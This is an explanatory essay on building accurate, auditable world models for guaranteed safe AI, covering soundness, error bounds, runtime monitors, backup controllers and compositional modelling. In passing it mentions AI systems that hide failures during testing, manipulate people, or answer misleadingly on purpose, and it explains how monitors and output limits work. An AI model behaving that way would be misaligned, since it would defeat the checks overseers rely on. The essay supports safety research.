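# Building World Models Accurate and Interpretable Enough to Support AI Safety Guarantees

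## Why a safety guarantee needs a model of the environment

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches that aim to give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability that it injures someone. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) named the family and defined it by three components. A world model describes mathematically what may happen in the environment after each action the AI system takes. A safety specification states, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves, or at least bounds, how far the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

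The proposal brought together researchers who had been working separately. Co-author Ben Goldhaber, interviewed with co-author Nora Ammann in the *Cognitive Revolution* podcast episode *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, recalls that several of them noticed at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 that their agendas were converging. Their paper's conclusion lists building accurate and interpretable world models as one of three hard technical problems still to solve.

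### The limits of testing

Developers mostly judge the safety of an AI system by testing it. In an evaluation, they give the system a finite set of questions or situations, sample its responses and estimate how often it behaves unsafely. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a British research programme, argues that either method can uncover a danger, but that finding none gives little assurance. Users will prompt a model in ways the tests omitted and build it into programs that call it repeatedly, and there are far too many possible programs to test.

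If an autonomous vehicle completes *n* independent test drives without an injury, a standard statistical rule puts its injury rate below about 3/*n* per drive, with 95% confidence. A million such drives therefore support a limit of about three injuries per million drives. This limit applies only to drives from the same mix of roads, weather and traffic, so it does not cover a city where cyclists habitually ride against the traffic. Ammann adds two reasons, specific to advanced AI, why test results may not hold in use. A system might conceal its failures during testing, and a powerful system might change the world so much after deployment that it operates in conditions no test covered.

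What Dalrymple wants instead is a statement about every starting condition *C* in an infinite family *I* of plausible ones:

for all *C* in *I*, the probability of an unsafe course of events starting from *C* is at most *p*.

A proof can establish a claim about infinitely many cases, which no finite list of tests can do. A proof about triangles, for example, covers triangles nobody has measured. But a proof about unobserved traffic needs premises about how traffic behaves, which come from the world model. Ammann compares this with civil engineering and says that about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Engineers can now use a model of materials and forces to calculate that a particular bridge has less than a one in a million chance of collapsing, but only if the load stays under a stated weight.

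Neither author wants to abandon testing. Goldhaber calls evaluations very valuable, and Ammann describes a model-based approach as one way, though perhaps not the only way, to reach quantitative guarantees.

### From commands to consequences

The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, explains the example of a self-driving car. A neural network takes in camera images, a location and a route, and outputs commands to accelerate, brake or steer. The world model represents the type and momentum of each surrounding object and uses Newtonian mechanics to predict how the objects will move. The specification rules out collisions and any acceleration above a set limit. Before the car carries out a command, the verifier uses the world model to predict the consequences and checks them against the specification. If the probability of a violation exceeds an agreed threshold, the car slows down or pulls over.

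In Labenz's sketch, the verifier simulates the next few moments. One simulated run is still only a test. To give a guarantee, the verifier must account for every future the world model permits. Goldhaber points out that the specification is also hard to write, because a car should almost never cross a double yellow line but should do so to avoid a person in the road.

Some useful properties of a neural network can be verified without a world model. One is adversarial robustness, which means that for a given image *x*, the network gives the same label to every image that differs from *x* by less than a small amount ε. This definition refers only to the network's inputs and outputs, so a verifier can work from the network alone. But whether a self-driving car injures anyone also depends on the environment, which determines the effects of the network's commands. For example, a braking command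 that is harmless on dry asphalt may be fatal on ice. Dalrymple therefore holds that specifications about inputs and outputs can capture robustness but no physical kind of safety.

Dalrymple's example specification limits the probability that the AI system harms someone who would have been unharmed if the system had done nothing. To evaluate it, the verifier must compare what happens when the system acts with what would happen if it did nothing. Only one of these can occur, so recorded data is not enough without a model.

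People disagree about how much of the world such a model must contain. In an online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defender of the approach argued that the model only needs to predict the variables that matter to the specification, over the range of outputs the AI system may produce. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling the earth's climate. A sceptic replied that the variables relevant to safety can depend on arbitrary intermediate events, so predicting them may be as hard as predicting everything else.

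The defender's argument is stronger for a car, because most questions about collisions can be settled by considering a few seconds and a stretch of road. The sceptic's point carries more weight for an AI system that writes software or gives open-ended advice, since its effects pass through many people and machines. Ammann says the framework does not suit a natural-language chatbot. Goldhaber would say it does not suit one yet, and hopes to start with infrastructure and software and then extend it to other areas.

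### The formal definition

Appendix B of the paper defines a world model as a function:

*m* : *S* × *A* → *P*(Δ(*O* × *S*))

*S* is the set of possible states of the environment. For the vehicle, a state specifies the position and speed of every road user, the grip of the road surface and anything else that affects the outcome. *A* is the set of actions open to the AI system, so *S* × *A* contains every pairing of a state with an action. *O* is the set of observations the sensors may report next. Observations are distinct from states because sensors miss parts of the environment, such as whatever is behind a parked van. Δ(*O* × *S*) is the set of all probability distributions over pairs of a next observation and a next state. *P* denotes the power set, the set of all subsets. Given a state and an action, *m* therefore returns a set of probability distributions over what the vehicle will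 observe next and what state the environment will be in. Applying *m* again to each possible new state, with the next action, extends the prediction to longer sequences of events.

Most of this is standard, but the *P* in *m* is unusual. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) formalises an AI agent's setting as a partially observable Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of an agent that acts without seeing the full state. There too, an action leads to a new state and a partial observation, but a single probability distribution governs each.

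Uncertainty comes in two kinds. Bayesian uncertainty can be expressed as a single probability distribution. For example, a manufacturer who has measured thousands of stops on wet asphalt can give a distribution for the next stopping distance. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which nobody can responsibly assign a single probability. Past records can't establish, for instance, the chance that a particular child hidden behind a particular van will run into the road. A modeller can express Knightian uncertainty as a credal set, a set of probability distributions any of which may be the true one.

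As an invented example, suppose the probability *q* that the child runs out is anywhere from 0 to 0.02. If the child runs out, a car at 50 km/h hits the child with probability 0.5, and a car at 20 km/h with probability 0.001. The overall probability of hitting the child is then at most 0.01 at 50 km/h and 0.00002 at 20 km/h. If the specification tolerates a probability of one in 10,000, the verifier rejects 50 km/h and accepts 20 km/h, without anyone having to guess *q*. If the modeller had guessed that *q* was 0.0001, the verifier would have accepted 50 km/h too.

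A model can also be too cautious. If the modeller lets *q* go as high as 1, even 20 km/h fails. Ammann defends some conservatism on the ground that nobody will get a model of a complex domain exactly right, but concedes that too much can rule out everything.

The definition does not specify how to write *m* down. One option is a probabilistic program, which makes random choices as it runs and so defines a probability distribution over its results. Users can update that distribution on data by giving more weight to the runs that agree with the data.

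### Six levels of world model

The paper ranks ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The vehicle can illustrate each level.

| Level | World model | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None that is explicit | A driving network, trained and tested on road data alone |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that generates road scenes in response to steering and braking |
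| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test against models from the scientific literature | A network that proposes many theories of skidding and gives due weight to the published ones |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full | A probabilistic program for traffic, with tyre engineers answerable for one part and pedestrian researchers for another |
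| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | A model of the brakes that provably covers everything mechanics allows them to do |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that the steering command never exceeds a fixed angle, whatever the sensors report |

Level 0 falls outside guaranteed safe AI by definition, because it has no explicit model for a proof to refer to. Level 1 has one, but nobody can inspect its assumptions. Ammann objects to opaque learned models because people who do not know what a model contains cannot tell how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions, and this objection applies to Level 1. Dalrymple's programme aims its world-modelling work at Levels 2 to 4, and each of these levels demands more than the one before. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research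 agenda that covers the same range of models, notes that they "remain challenging to construct".

Level 5 is at the top of the ranking even though it uses no world model. In the notation above, it is a function that always returns all of Δ(*O* × *S*) and so excludes nothing. A guarantee at this level is the strongest available because it depends on no assumption about the environment that could be false, but for the same reason it can cover very little. "The car injures no one" has no Level 5 proof, because in some possible world a pedestrian falls from a footbridge onto the bonnet. It may be possible to prove a limit on the steering angle, because that concerns only the network's outputs.

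One system can combine several levels. Ammann suggests that abstractions of physics may be feasible for tamper-proof hardware, while messier parts of the same model could be less rigorous and have wider uncertainty.

### What "world model" usually means in 2026

Researchers elsewhere in AI use the term "world model" differently, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* reports no consensus among them on what a world model fundamentally is. Bariach describes two common senses in *When AI & Human Worlds Collide*. Interactive world models, such as Google DeepMind's Genie, generate environments for people to explore and for AI agents to train in. A simulator of this sort would be a Level 1 world model if it were used to check a driving system. Internal world models are compressed representations inside an agent that help it plan.

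In guaranteed safe AI, the world model is separate from the AI system it helps to check. A driving network may well have its own internal model of traffic, but the verifier does not rely on it. Labenz asked whether the two models might still share the same mistakes. Goldhaber expects some overlap, since AI developers train their systems on much the same human knowledge, but hopes that a separate representation people can audit will help.

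A low average error is not enough for a safety guarantee, because a model can still fail in the cases a planner selects. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models, points out that a planner searching for the best action tends to find actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. The survey also contrasts physics simulators, which may come with explicit assumptions about where they are valid, with learned simulators, whose validity depends on their data and on how well they generalise.

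*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives an example involving vehicles. A model may have learned that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but a safety engineer needs to know how the risk changes when visibility drops or the sensors degrade, and at what point the original safety case stops applying. Current learned models usually don't include such assumptions and limits.

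A verifier cannot make up for what the world model leaves out. If the model omits black ice, the car can skid on it even if the proof is flawless. A runtime monitor, which compares the model's predictions with observations while the car is driving, may catch the error, but perhaps too late. Catching it earlier requires someone to notice the omission, which is why Dalrymple wants teams of people to audit the model before anyone relies on it. The open problem is to build a world model that is accurate enough for a proof about it to apply to the real world, and readable enough for people to judge whether it is.

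## What counts as accurate enough

A safety proof can use a world model that makes imprecise predictions, as long as they are reliable and rule out the harm. For example, to show that a server room never reaches 60°C, engineers only need a model that reliably predicts a temperature below 50°C. If the room reaches 43°C, that prediction is still correct, whereas a more precise prediction of 41.3°C would be wrong.

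Precision is how narrowly a model pins down the outcome. A sound model, also called a sound overapproximation, allows everything the real system can do, and perhaps more, so whatever a verifier proves safe in the model is safe in reality. Tightness is how little the model allows beyond what can really happen. A sound model that is not tight produces vacuous bounds, which are true but too loose to be useful.

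### A worked example

In this invented example, engineers believe that a cooling system has a probability between 0.001 and 0.003 of failing in any given hour, regardless of what happened in earlier hours. Using the highest rate, the probability of a failure within 24 hours is at most 1 − 0.997²⁴, or about 7.0%. The specification allows up to 10%, so the verifier accepts the system.

| Hourly failure probability in the model | True hourly probability | Proved limit on daily risk | True daily risk | Result |
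|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.003 | 0.002 | 7.0% | 4.7% | Sound and tight enough |
| 0.001 to 0.003 | 0.005 | 7.0% | 11.3% | Unsound |
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.005 | 92.0% | 11.3% | Sound but vacuous |

In the second row, the proof is valid but its premise is false. Widening the interval to 0–0.1 makes the model sound again, but it only guarantees that the risk of failure is at most 92%, which is too high to justify switching the system on. To get that bound under 10%, the engineers must show that the hourly rate never exceeds about 0.0044, which they can only learn by studying pumps and filters.

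A model's structure can be unsound even when its numbers are right. Suppose the engineers add a second cooling system whose daily risk of failure is also at most 7.0%. If the two systems fail independently, the daily risk of losing both is at most 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.5%. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls this kind of calculation a common technique in safety engineering. But if both systems share a power supply, one fault can stop them together, and the engineers can only claim that the daily risk of losing both is at most 7.0%.

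The paper also defines soundness formally for simplified models. Let *f* move the real system forward one step, let *a* translate an exact state into coarser descriptions, and let *g* move the coarse model forward one step. The coarse model is a sound abstraction if

*f* ∘ *a* ⪯ *a* ∘ *g*

where the function on the left of each pair acts first. In words, stepping and then abstracting must stay within abstracting and then stepping. Suppose the coarse model of the server room has only the states "normal", "warm" and "overheating". If a blocked filter and a full load can together take a normal room to overheating in one step, the coarse model must allow that jump from "normal", although most normal rooms never make it. Since the condition holds at each step, it also holds over any number of steps. The price is some tightness, because the model treats every normal room as if it might be the worst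 one.

### How errors add up

A footnote in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a simple way to allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that, relative to the model, the AI system meets the specification for *n* steps. The model is right at every step with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the system meets the specification in the real world with at least that probability.

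With ε = 0.001, the lower bound on the probability of safety is 0.905 after 100 steps and 0.368 after 1,000. If each step lasts one second, 1,000 steps take less than 17 minutes. The true probability of safety may be much higher, since many modelling errors do no harm, but the bound doesn't account for this.

To use the bound, engineers need a value for ε, which they could estimate by comparing the model's predictions with observations. By the rule for test drives in the previous section, *N* independent steps without an error support an ε of about 3/*N*, with 95% confidence. For a bound of 0.99 over 1,000 steps, ε must be about 0.00001, which takes some 300,000 error-free steps. This is still testing and has the same limits, but it may be a better kind because comparing a model of brakes with recorded stops endangers nobody.

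The value of ε also depends on how the actions are chosen. Suppose a model is wrong about 10 of 10,000 possible plans. A plan picked at random has a 0.001 probability of being wrongly modelled. But if an error makes one of the 10 plans look best, a planner that picks the plan with the highest predicted benefit will choose it every time, so ε is 1 for the chosen plan. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about uncertainty estimates in learned models, which may be right on average but wrong for the plans a planner selects.

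The bound therefore holds under a strong optimiser only if ε holds for every state and action, including those the optimiser seeks out. A sound model meets this requirement because the consequences it allows for each action include the real ones. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a similar warning about safety specifications, citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

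Only some prediction errors matter to safety. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant judgement, such as which plans count as feasible, which is safest or how much margin remains. In their hypothetical example, a robot loses track of an obstacle it can no longer see, so its model predicts a clear path. The planner takes that path, and a delay in the controls leaves too little time to stop. The survey also cites evidence that predicting individual steps more accurately does not necessarily improve control. It notes that small errors can grow because each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction.

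### Missing rules and missing measurements

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can build models that are both sound and tight outside a few well-understood settings. One critic argued in 2024 that a proof needs a complete set of rules, which biology lacks. To predict exactly whether a new virus will harm people, scientists would have to simulate a body of some 36 trillion cells for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

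Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, discusses the same example in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed requiring DNA synthesis machines to prove their products safe. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proving a sequence safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro answers that the proposal assumed a list of approved sequences, perhaps from a biosafety board, so the machine would only have to prove that it makes nothing else. That is much easier to prove, but whoever writes the list still has to judge which sequences are safe.

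Ammann responds by replacing exact prediction with a bound. To show that a virus cannot infect people, scientists could model every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells, each within a tiny patch of cell membrane, without having to predict the course of an illness. If no pairing lets the virus into a cell, it cannot infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, so it gives up tightness for soundness. Ammann concedes that the scheme is beyond current capabilities. It also addresses only one kind of harm, since a DNA sequence that encodes a poison can be dangerous without helping a virus enter a cell.

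The 2024 critic next objected that even with perfect rules, a simulation needs measurements of its starting state. Researchers who had mapped about a millionth of a human brain already had 1.4 petabytes of data. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* partly concedes the point, acknowledging that physics alone cannot establish whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells.

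Ammann replies that only exact predictions need complete initial conditions. A model can start from a range, such as a room temperature between 15°C and 30°C, and track everything that could happen from there. This works well if the range stays narrow or shrinks, but in a chaotic system it grows. If an uncertainty of 0.1°C doubles at every step, it exceeds 100°C after ten steps, and the bound is too wide to be useful. Ammann therefore recommends the approach for domains with a solid scientific basis and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

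### Whether the model matches the world

Hatfield-Dodds's more general complaint in the talk is that a world model doesn't solve the safety problem ("You've just moved it around a bit"), because someone must still show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put the effort into threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or would not happen.

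*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, since engineers can dispute a stated failure rate of 0.003 more easily than an assumption nobody has noticed. But an explicit assumption may still be false, and a cautious one may yield a bound of only 92%.

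In a later online exchange, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound models with non-vacuous bounds are feasible, and asked for a demonstration project. Ammann points to existing uses of formal methods in passenger aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles. These show that model-based proofs can be useful in engineered settings, but their scope is often narrow. The 2024 critic cites the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified that its software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that it would land safely. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

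Another of Ammann's examples shows that a model can be useful without being sound. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, which the simulation approximated with three extra springs. The robot plays well, but nobody has certified how far the springs' behavior can differ from that of real rubber. A proof that the ball never leaves the table would require that knowledge, even though winning most rallies doesn't.

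### Modelling people

A commenter in the same discussion asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* expresses doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and interpretable, and proposes a nondeterministic world model instead. This model gives a set of possible behaviours for each person, without probabilities, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set.

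This can work for physical movement. A model might allow a pedestrian to move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. Someone standing 2 metres from the lane then needs at least two-thirds of a second to reach it, whatever they are thinking. The model is sound for everyone except runners, and raising the limit would include them. The drawback is that the car must drive as if anyone on the pavement might step out.

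Persuasion is much harder to handle this way. If the model allows people to respond to a message in any way, every message could lead to a harmful response, so the verifier rejects them all. If the modeller excludes some responses, they are making claims about psychology that a manipulative AI system might prove false.

Ammann's answer is to limit what the AI system can communicate. If a verifier proves that a proposed solution is the only correct one, the system can choose only between giving that answer and declining to answer, which gives it at most one bit of influence and no room for a hidden message. Where a task has many correct solutions, engineers could instead limit how much information the choice among them carries. The commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would fit such restrictions. This is probably the central question, because the method achieves safety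 by giving up open-ended conversation. Ammann accepts that the approach suits problems that depend on the actions of individual people as poorly as it suits chatbots. Running a power grid is a better fit than advising one person, because a grid operator can rely on the average behaviour of a million households.

### Monitors and backup controllers

If engineers can't be sure that a model is sound, they can add a runtime monitor that triggers a fallback when the model's predictions fail. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so the system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. The backup has its own world model, which makes weaker assumptions about the environment.

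One such design, which Ammann recommends, is the black-box simplex architecture. An advanced controller runs the system while a simpler one stands by. In the server room, an AI system might adjust the cooling to save energy, with a backup that runs every pump at full power. The verifier checks whether full power could still prevent overheating from every state the room might reach within the next two steps, so it doesn't have to predict the whole day. If not, the backup takes over while it can still prevent overheating.

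Such proofs are easier because they cover short periods, but short periods alone do not stop errors from adding up. With ε = 0.001, a ten-step proof holds with probability 0.99, but the probability that a hundred of these hold in a row, over 1,000 steps, is again 0.368. If the monitor catches 99 of every 100 model errors in time for the backup to act, the effective ε falls to 0.00001 and the bound after 1,000 steps rises to about 0.99. The engineers must then justify the figure of 99 in 100, including for errors that an optimiser has found.

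Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. That applies to an unconditional guarantee, but a guarantee relative to a world model holds only while the model is right, and a monitor tests whether it is. The safety of the whole system then depends partly on the monitor's reliability, which engineers have usually measured but not proved.

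A monitor may also detect an error correctly but only after the system has left the region from which its backup can recover. Wang and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in which a world model helped detect unexpected forces on a real quadcopter, but the result did not establish that a backup could have prevented an accident. The backup's interventions can also corrupt later versions of the model. If the AI proposes to slow the pumps and the backup runs them at full power, the log must record full power. Otherwise the next version of the model will learn that slow pumps cool the room.

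### Whether dangerous AI implies accurate models

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also answers the objection that the world is too complex to model. Many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that carries out complicated plans very reliably. Such a system must be able to predict the results of its actions, so if AI can become that dangerous, sufficiently accurate models must be possible.

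A later theorem supports part of this argument. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered environments with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and no dead ends, all of it visible to the agent. Their agent can pursue any goal made of up to *n* successive sub-goals, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who can observe its choices can then estimate the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The estimate *P̂* satisfies

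|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The researcher asks the agent to try an action many times and to use its first move to choose between two predictions, that a certain outcome will follow at most *k* times or that it will follow more than *k* times. A competent agent picks the likelier option. The researcher repeats this with different values of *k*. The value at which the agent's choice switches, divided by the number of tries, gives an estimate of *P*.

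The estimates improve as the agent handles longer goals, but they are poor for rare events. With *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for an outcome with probability 0.5. For the cooling system's 0.003, the limit is about 0.008, nearly three times the probability itself. Reducing that limit to 0.001 would require goals of about 6,650 steps. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent need not learn low-probability transitions, and these are often the ones a safety guarantee concerns. They also prove that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action need not contain such a model.

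*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the full state, provided that δ is below one half. The extension relies on goals that refer to the true state of the environment. An agent whose goals refer only to its observations can be optimal without knowing the underlying world, so the result is weaker for a system that learns about its surroundings through sensors.

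The argument from danger has another gap. A dangerous AI system needs to predict only the plan it intends to carry out, and can choose one whose results are easy to foresee, whereas a verifier needs limits on the harm from every plan the system might propose. The theorem's agents come closer to what a verifier needs because they succeed at a very wide range of goals, but an AI system could be dangerous without being so general. Even if a good enough model is possible, people might get it only after the dangerous system exists.

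The theorem also doesn't make the model inside an agent readable. The researcher must supply the list of states and actions before asking any questions, and gets back a table of probabilities. In experiments by Richens and colleagues with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered such tables with low average error, even from agents that failed completely at some goals. A table for that environment has 2,000 entries, and one for a city would be far larger. An agent that deliberately chose badly would violate the theorem's assumptions, so its answers could be misleading. An engineer who read a correct entry of 0.003 for a cooling failure would still not know whether the cause was a worn pump or a blocked filter, or when the number would stop being true.

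## What counts as interpretable enough, and the languages designed for it

A world model is interpretable enough for a safety guarantee if the people who rely on the guarantee can audit it. Suppose a model of a server room gives the cooling system a failure probability of 0.003 per hour. An auditor must be able to find that number and the conditions under which it applies, such as the pumps being less than five years old. If the model predicts overheating, the auditor must be able to trace the prediction to its cause, such as a worn pump or a blocked filter. An auditor who thinks 0.003 is too low must also be able to change it and check whether the guarantee still holds.

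Regulators in some other industries already work this way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that developers there must state every assumption behind their claim that a system's risk is acceptable, and the regulator can challenge any of them.

### Readable code is not enough

A model can be easy to read but hard to understand. In a well-known toy model of an insect population, *x* is this year's population as a share of the largest possible one, and next year's share is 4*x*(1 − *x*). Any biologist can read that formula and dispute the 4. But nobody can tell by looking at it that a population that starts at 0.300 will be at 0.04 after ten years, while one that starts at 0.301 will be at 0.62.

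A verifier can partly make up for this, because it works out the consequences. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof, so people need to understand the checker but not the proof. In the second version of the *Safeguarded AI* thesis, Ammann (2026) expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people must audit.

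People often discover a missing assumption by noticing an absurd consequence. For example, a model might predict that a server room will stay cool during a power cut because its builders forgot to specify that the cooling pumps need electricity. Auditors therefore need to query a model as well as read it. Ammann wants tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

### The chess argument

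Another route to a guarantee would be to extract the AI system's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, in a readable form and prove that the policy is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a readable world model may be easier to make than a readable policy. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well, and the axioms of Euclidean geometry are much simpler than a program good at proving theorems from them.

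The argument is plausible where the environment follows a few known rules, as in chess. People invented chess, so they have its complete rules, but nobody has such a list for city traffic. Even complete rules may reveal little, since a beginner who knows all the rules of chess often can't tell which side is winning. The paper leaves whether the world model or the policy is easier to make readable as an empirical question, to be settled separately for each domain.

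The paper expresses doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and readable, because a highly accurate model of people would amount to an artificial general intelligence, and there is little reason to expect one to be readable. The nondeterministic pedestrian model is easy to audit because it does not predict what the pedestrian will do.

### Smaller models can be harder to read

Interpretability can also conflict with computational efficiency. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) considers an operator who tests an AI agent in a simulated world before releasing it. The agent can only act and observe outcomes. The paper defines the agent's interface as the probabilities of all outcome sequences given each sequence of actions. No agent can distinguish two world models that produce the same interface, so the operator can choose whichever is more useful.

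Their example, slightly altered here, is a robot with a deck of 52 cards. The robot can deal the top card, seeing only whether it is red or black, or gather all the cards and shuffle. A full model tracks the order of the deck, which has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possibilities. But to predict the colours, the model needs only the numbers of red and black cards dealt since the last shuffle, which have 27 × 27 = 729 combinations. After 10 red and 6 black cards, for instance, the next card is red with probability 16/36. (In the original, the robot returns each card to the bottom of the deck, so after a full round it would also need to remember the order of the colours.)

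Here the smaller model is also easier to understand, but smaller models are not always easier to understand. The usual way to shrink a model is to merge states that behave identically. Some redundancy can remain, because one state's predictions may follow from those of several others without matching any of them. Rosas and colleagues show that the operator can always remove this redundancy from a finite model by allowing negative probabilities inside it, while the predicted outcomes still have ordinary probabilities.

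A three-sided coin whose sides have "probabilities" 0.6, −0.1 and 0.5 illustrates what a model loses when it allows negative probabilities. An observer who cannot tell the first two sides apart sees a fair coin, and one who cannot tell the last two apart sees a coin with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Both observers see valid probabilities, but nobody could flip the coin itself. Similarly, a model with negative probabilities predicts correctly but has no possible histories for an auditor to follow. The researchers call such a model a generalised transducer, and it needs the least memory.

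Their second construction, the ε-transducer, shows what an agent could learn. It groups all histories after which the agent should expect the same outcomes, whatever it does next. In the card game, these groups are the 729 pairs of counts. Rosas and colleagues prove that this is the smallest model that relies only on past actions and outcomes, and that every other such model reduces to it.

The third construction comes closest to meeting an auditor's needs, because it works backwards from a bad outcome to its origins. An operator can run a model exactly in reverse only if the previous state depends on nothing but the present state and the action that led to it. Moving the top card to the bottom meets this condition, but shuffling generally doesn't, because the order before the shuffle depends on what the robot did earlier. When exact reversal isn't possible, the operator can still use the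 record of actions and outcomes to calculate how probable each starting state was.

These theorems concern models that reproduce the interface perfectly, so they do not show how much an operator could gain by accepting small errors. They also use single probability distributions and do not cover Knightian uncertainty. The paper's definition of interpretability does not require that a person can understand the model, so an ε-transducer with a billion states would count as interpretable.

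Keeping only what the agent can observe creates a further problem for a safety guarantee. The 729-state model does not give the probability that the ace of spades comes next. If the ace stands for an injury that the robot has no sensor to detect, the compressed model omits what the specification is about. The operator would have to add the injury to the list of outcomes, which may make the model much larger.

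### One foundation for many notations

Engineers can build a model from parts that different experts can read, instead of compressing the whole model. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding agency, is trying to make this possible through Safeguarded AI, the programme Dalrymple founded. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the programme's budget as £59 million.

Experts already have good notations for many kinds of system, and a single data centre might need several of them.

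| Notation | What it describes | Use in a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Differential equation | Quantities that change continuously | Air temperature |
| Markov process | Random changes whose probabilities depend only on the current state | Pump failures |
| Petri net | Tokens that move between places as resources are used or produced | Spare filters in store, in transit and in use |
| Hybrid automaton | Continuous change with switches between modes | A thermostat that turns pumps on and off |

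These notations are hard to combine. If an engineer copies a failure rate from one program into another by hand, the conditions under which it holds can easily get lost. Ammann wants a common substrate, a mathematical foundation in which people can express all these notations and join models written in them. It should support both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty and allow systems with infinitely many states. Ammann compares the most ambitious form of the project to the relational model that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970, which became the basis for SQL databases.

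A thermal engineer could then keep reading equations while a logistics expert read a Petri net. They wouldn't need to know the underlying mathematics, but they would have to trust that their models had been translated into it correctly.

### Joining two systems at an interface

The basic method for joining models safely is assume-guarantee reasoning, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced. For each part, engineers state what they assume about its inputs and what they guarantee about its outputs. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, write *u*(*s*, *a*) for the next state of a part in state *s* with input *a*, and *v*(*s*) for its output. If φ says which states are safe, α states the assumption and γ the guarantee, the engineers must prove that

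φ(*s*) and α(*a*) together imply φ(*u*(*s*, *a*))

φ(*s*) implies γ(*v*(*s*))

A safe state stays safe as long as the inputs meet the assumption, and every safe state produces an output that meets the guarantee.

In an invented example, a chiller supplies cold water to the server room. Each hour, the water temperature becomes half its previous value plus 0.2 times the outdoor temperature. If the water is at most 14°C and the outdoor air at most 35°C, the water an hour later is at most 7 + 7 = 14°C. The room temperature becomes half its previous value, plus the water temperature, plus 5°C from the servers. If the room is at most 40°C and the water at most 15°C, the room an hour later is at most 20 + 15 + 5 = 40°C.

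To join the two models, the engineers only need to check that the chiller's guarantee of 14°C satisfies the room's assumption of 15°C. It does, so if both parts start in a safe state, the room never exceeds 40°C while the outdoor air stays at or below 35°C.

Suppose an auditor objects that the city reached 40°C last summer. If that heat lasted, the water would approach 16°C, which breaks the room's assumption, and the room would approach 42°C. The auditor can trace the excess to the assumption about the weather. The engineers can fit a stronger chiller and prove its guarantee without redoing the proof about the room.

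### What the newer mathematics adds

The chiller's one-line model is a simplification, and a manufacturer might have a far more detailed one. Double categorical systems theory, developed by David Jaz Myers and others, treats joining systems and comparing them as separate operations. A double category is a mathematical structure with two kinds of arrow, here one for each operation, and rules relating them. If each step of the detailed model corresponds to a step of the simple one, engineers can prove a property of the simple model and apply the proof to the detailed one. An auditor could then read the simple model. The theory covers random processes as well as deterministic machines and differential equations.

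Random behaviour over time caused difficulties in earlier versions. Suppose a pump is off with probability 0.5 in each of three hours. If the hours are independent, the pump is off for all three with probability 0.125. If it stays in whatever state it starts in, the probability is 0.5. A model that records only the hourly probabilities does not distinguish these cases, although the room is four times as likely to overheat in the second. *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (Wang, 2025) therefore tracks joint probabilities across time.

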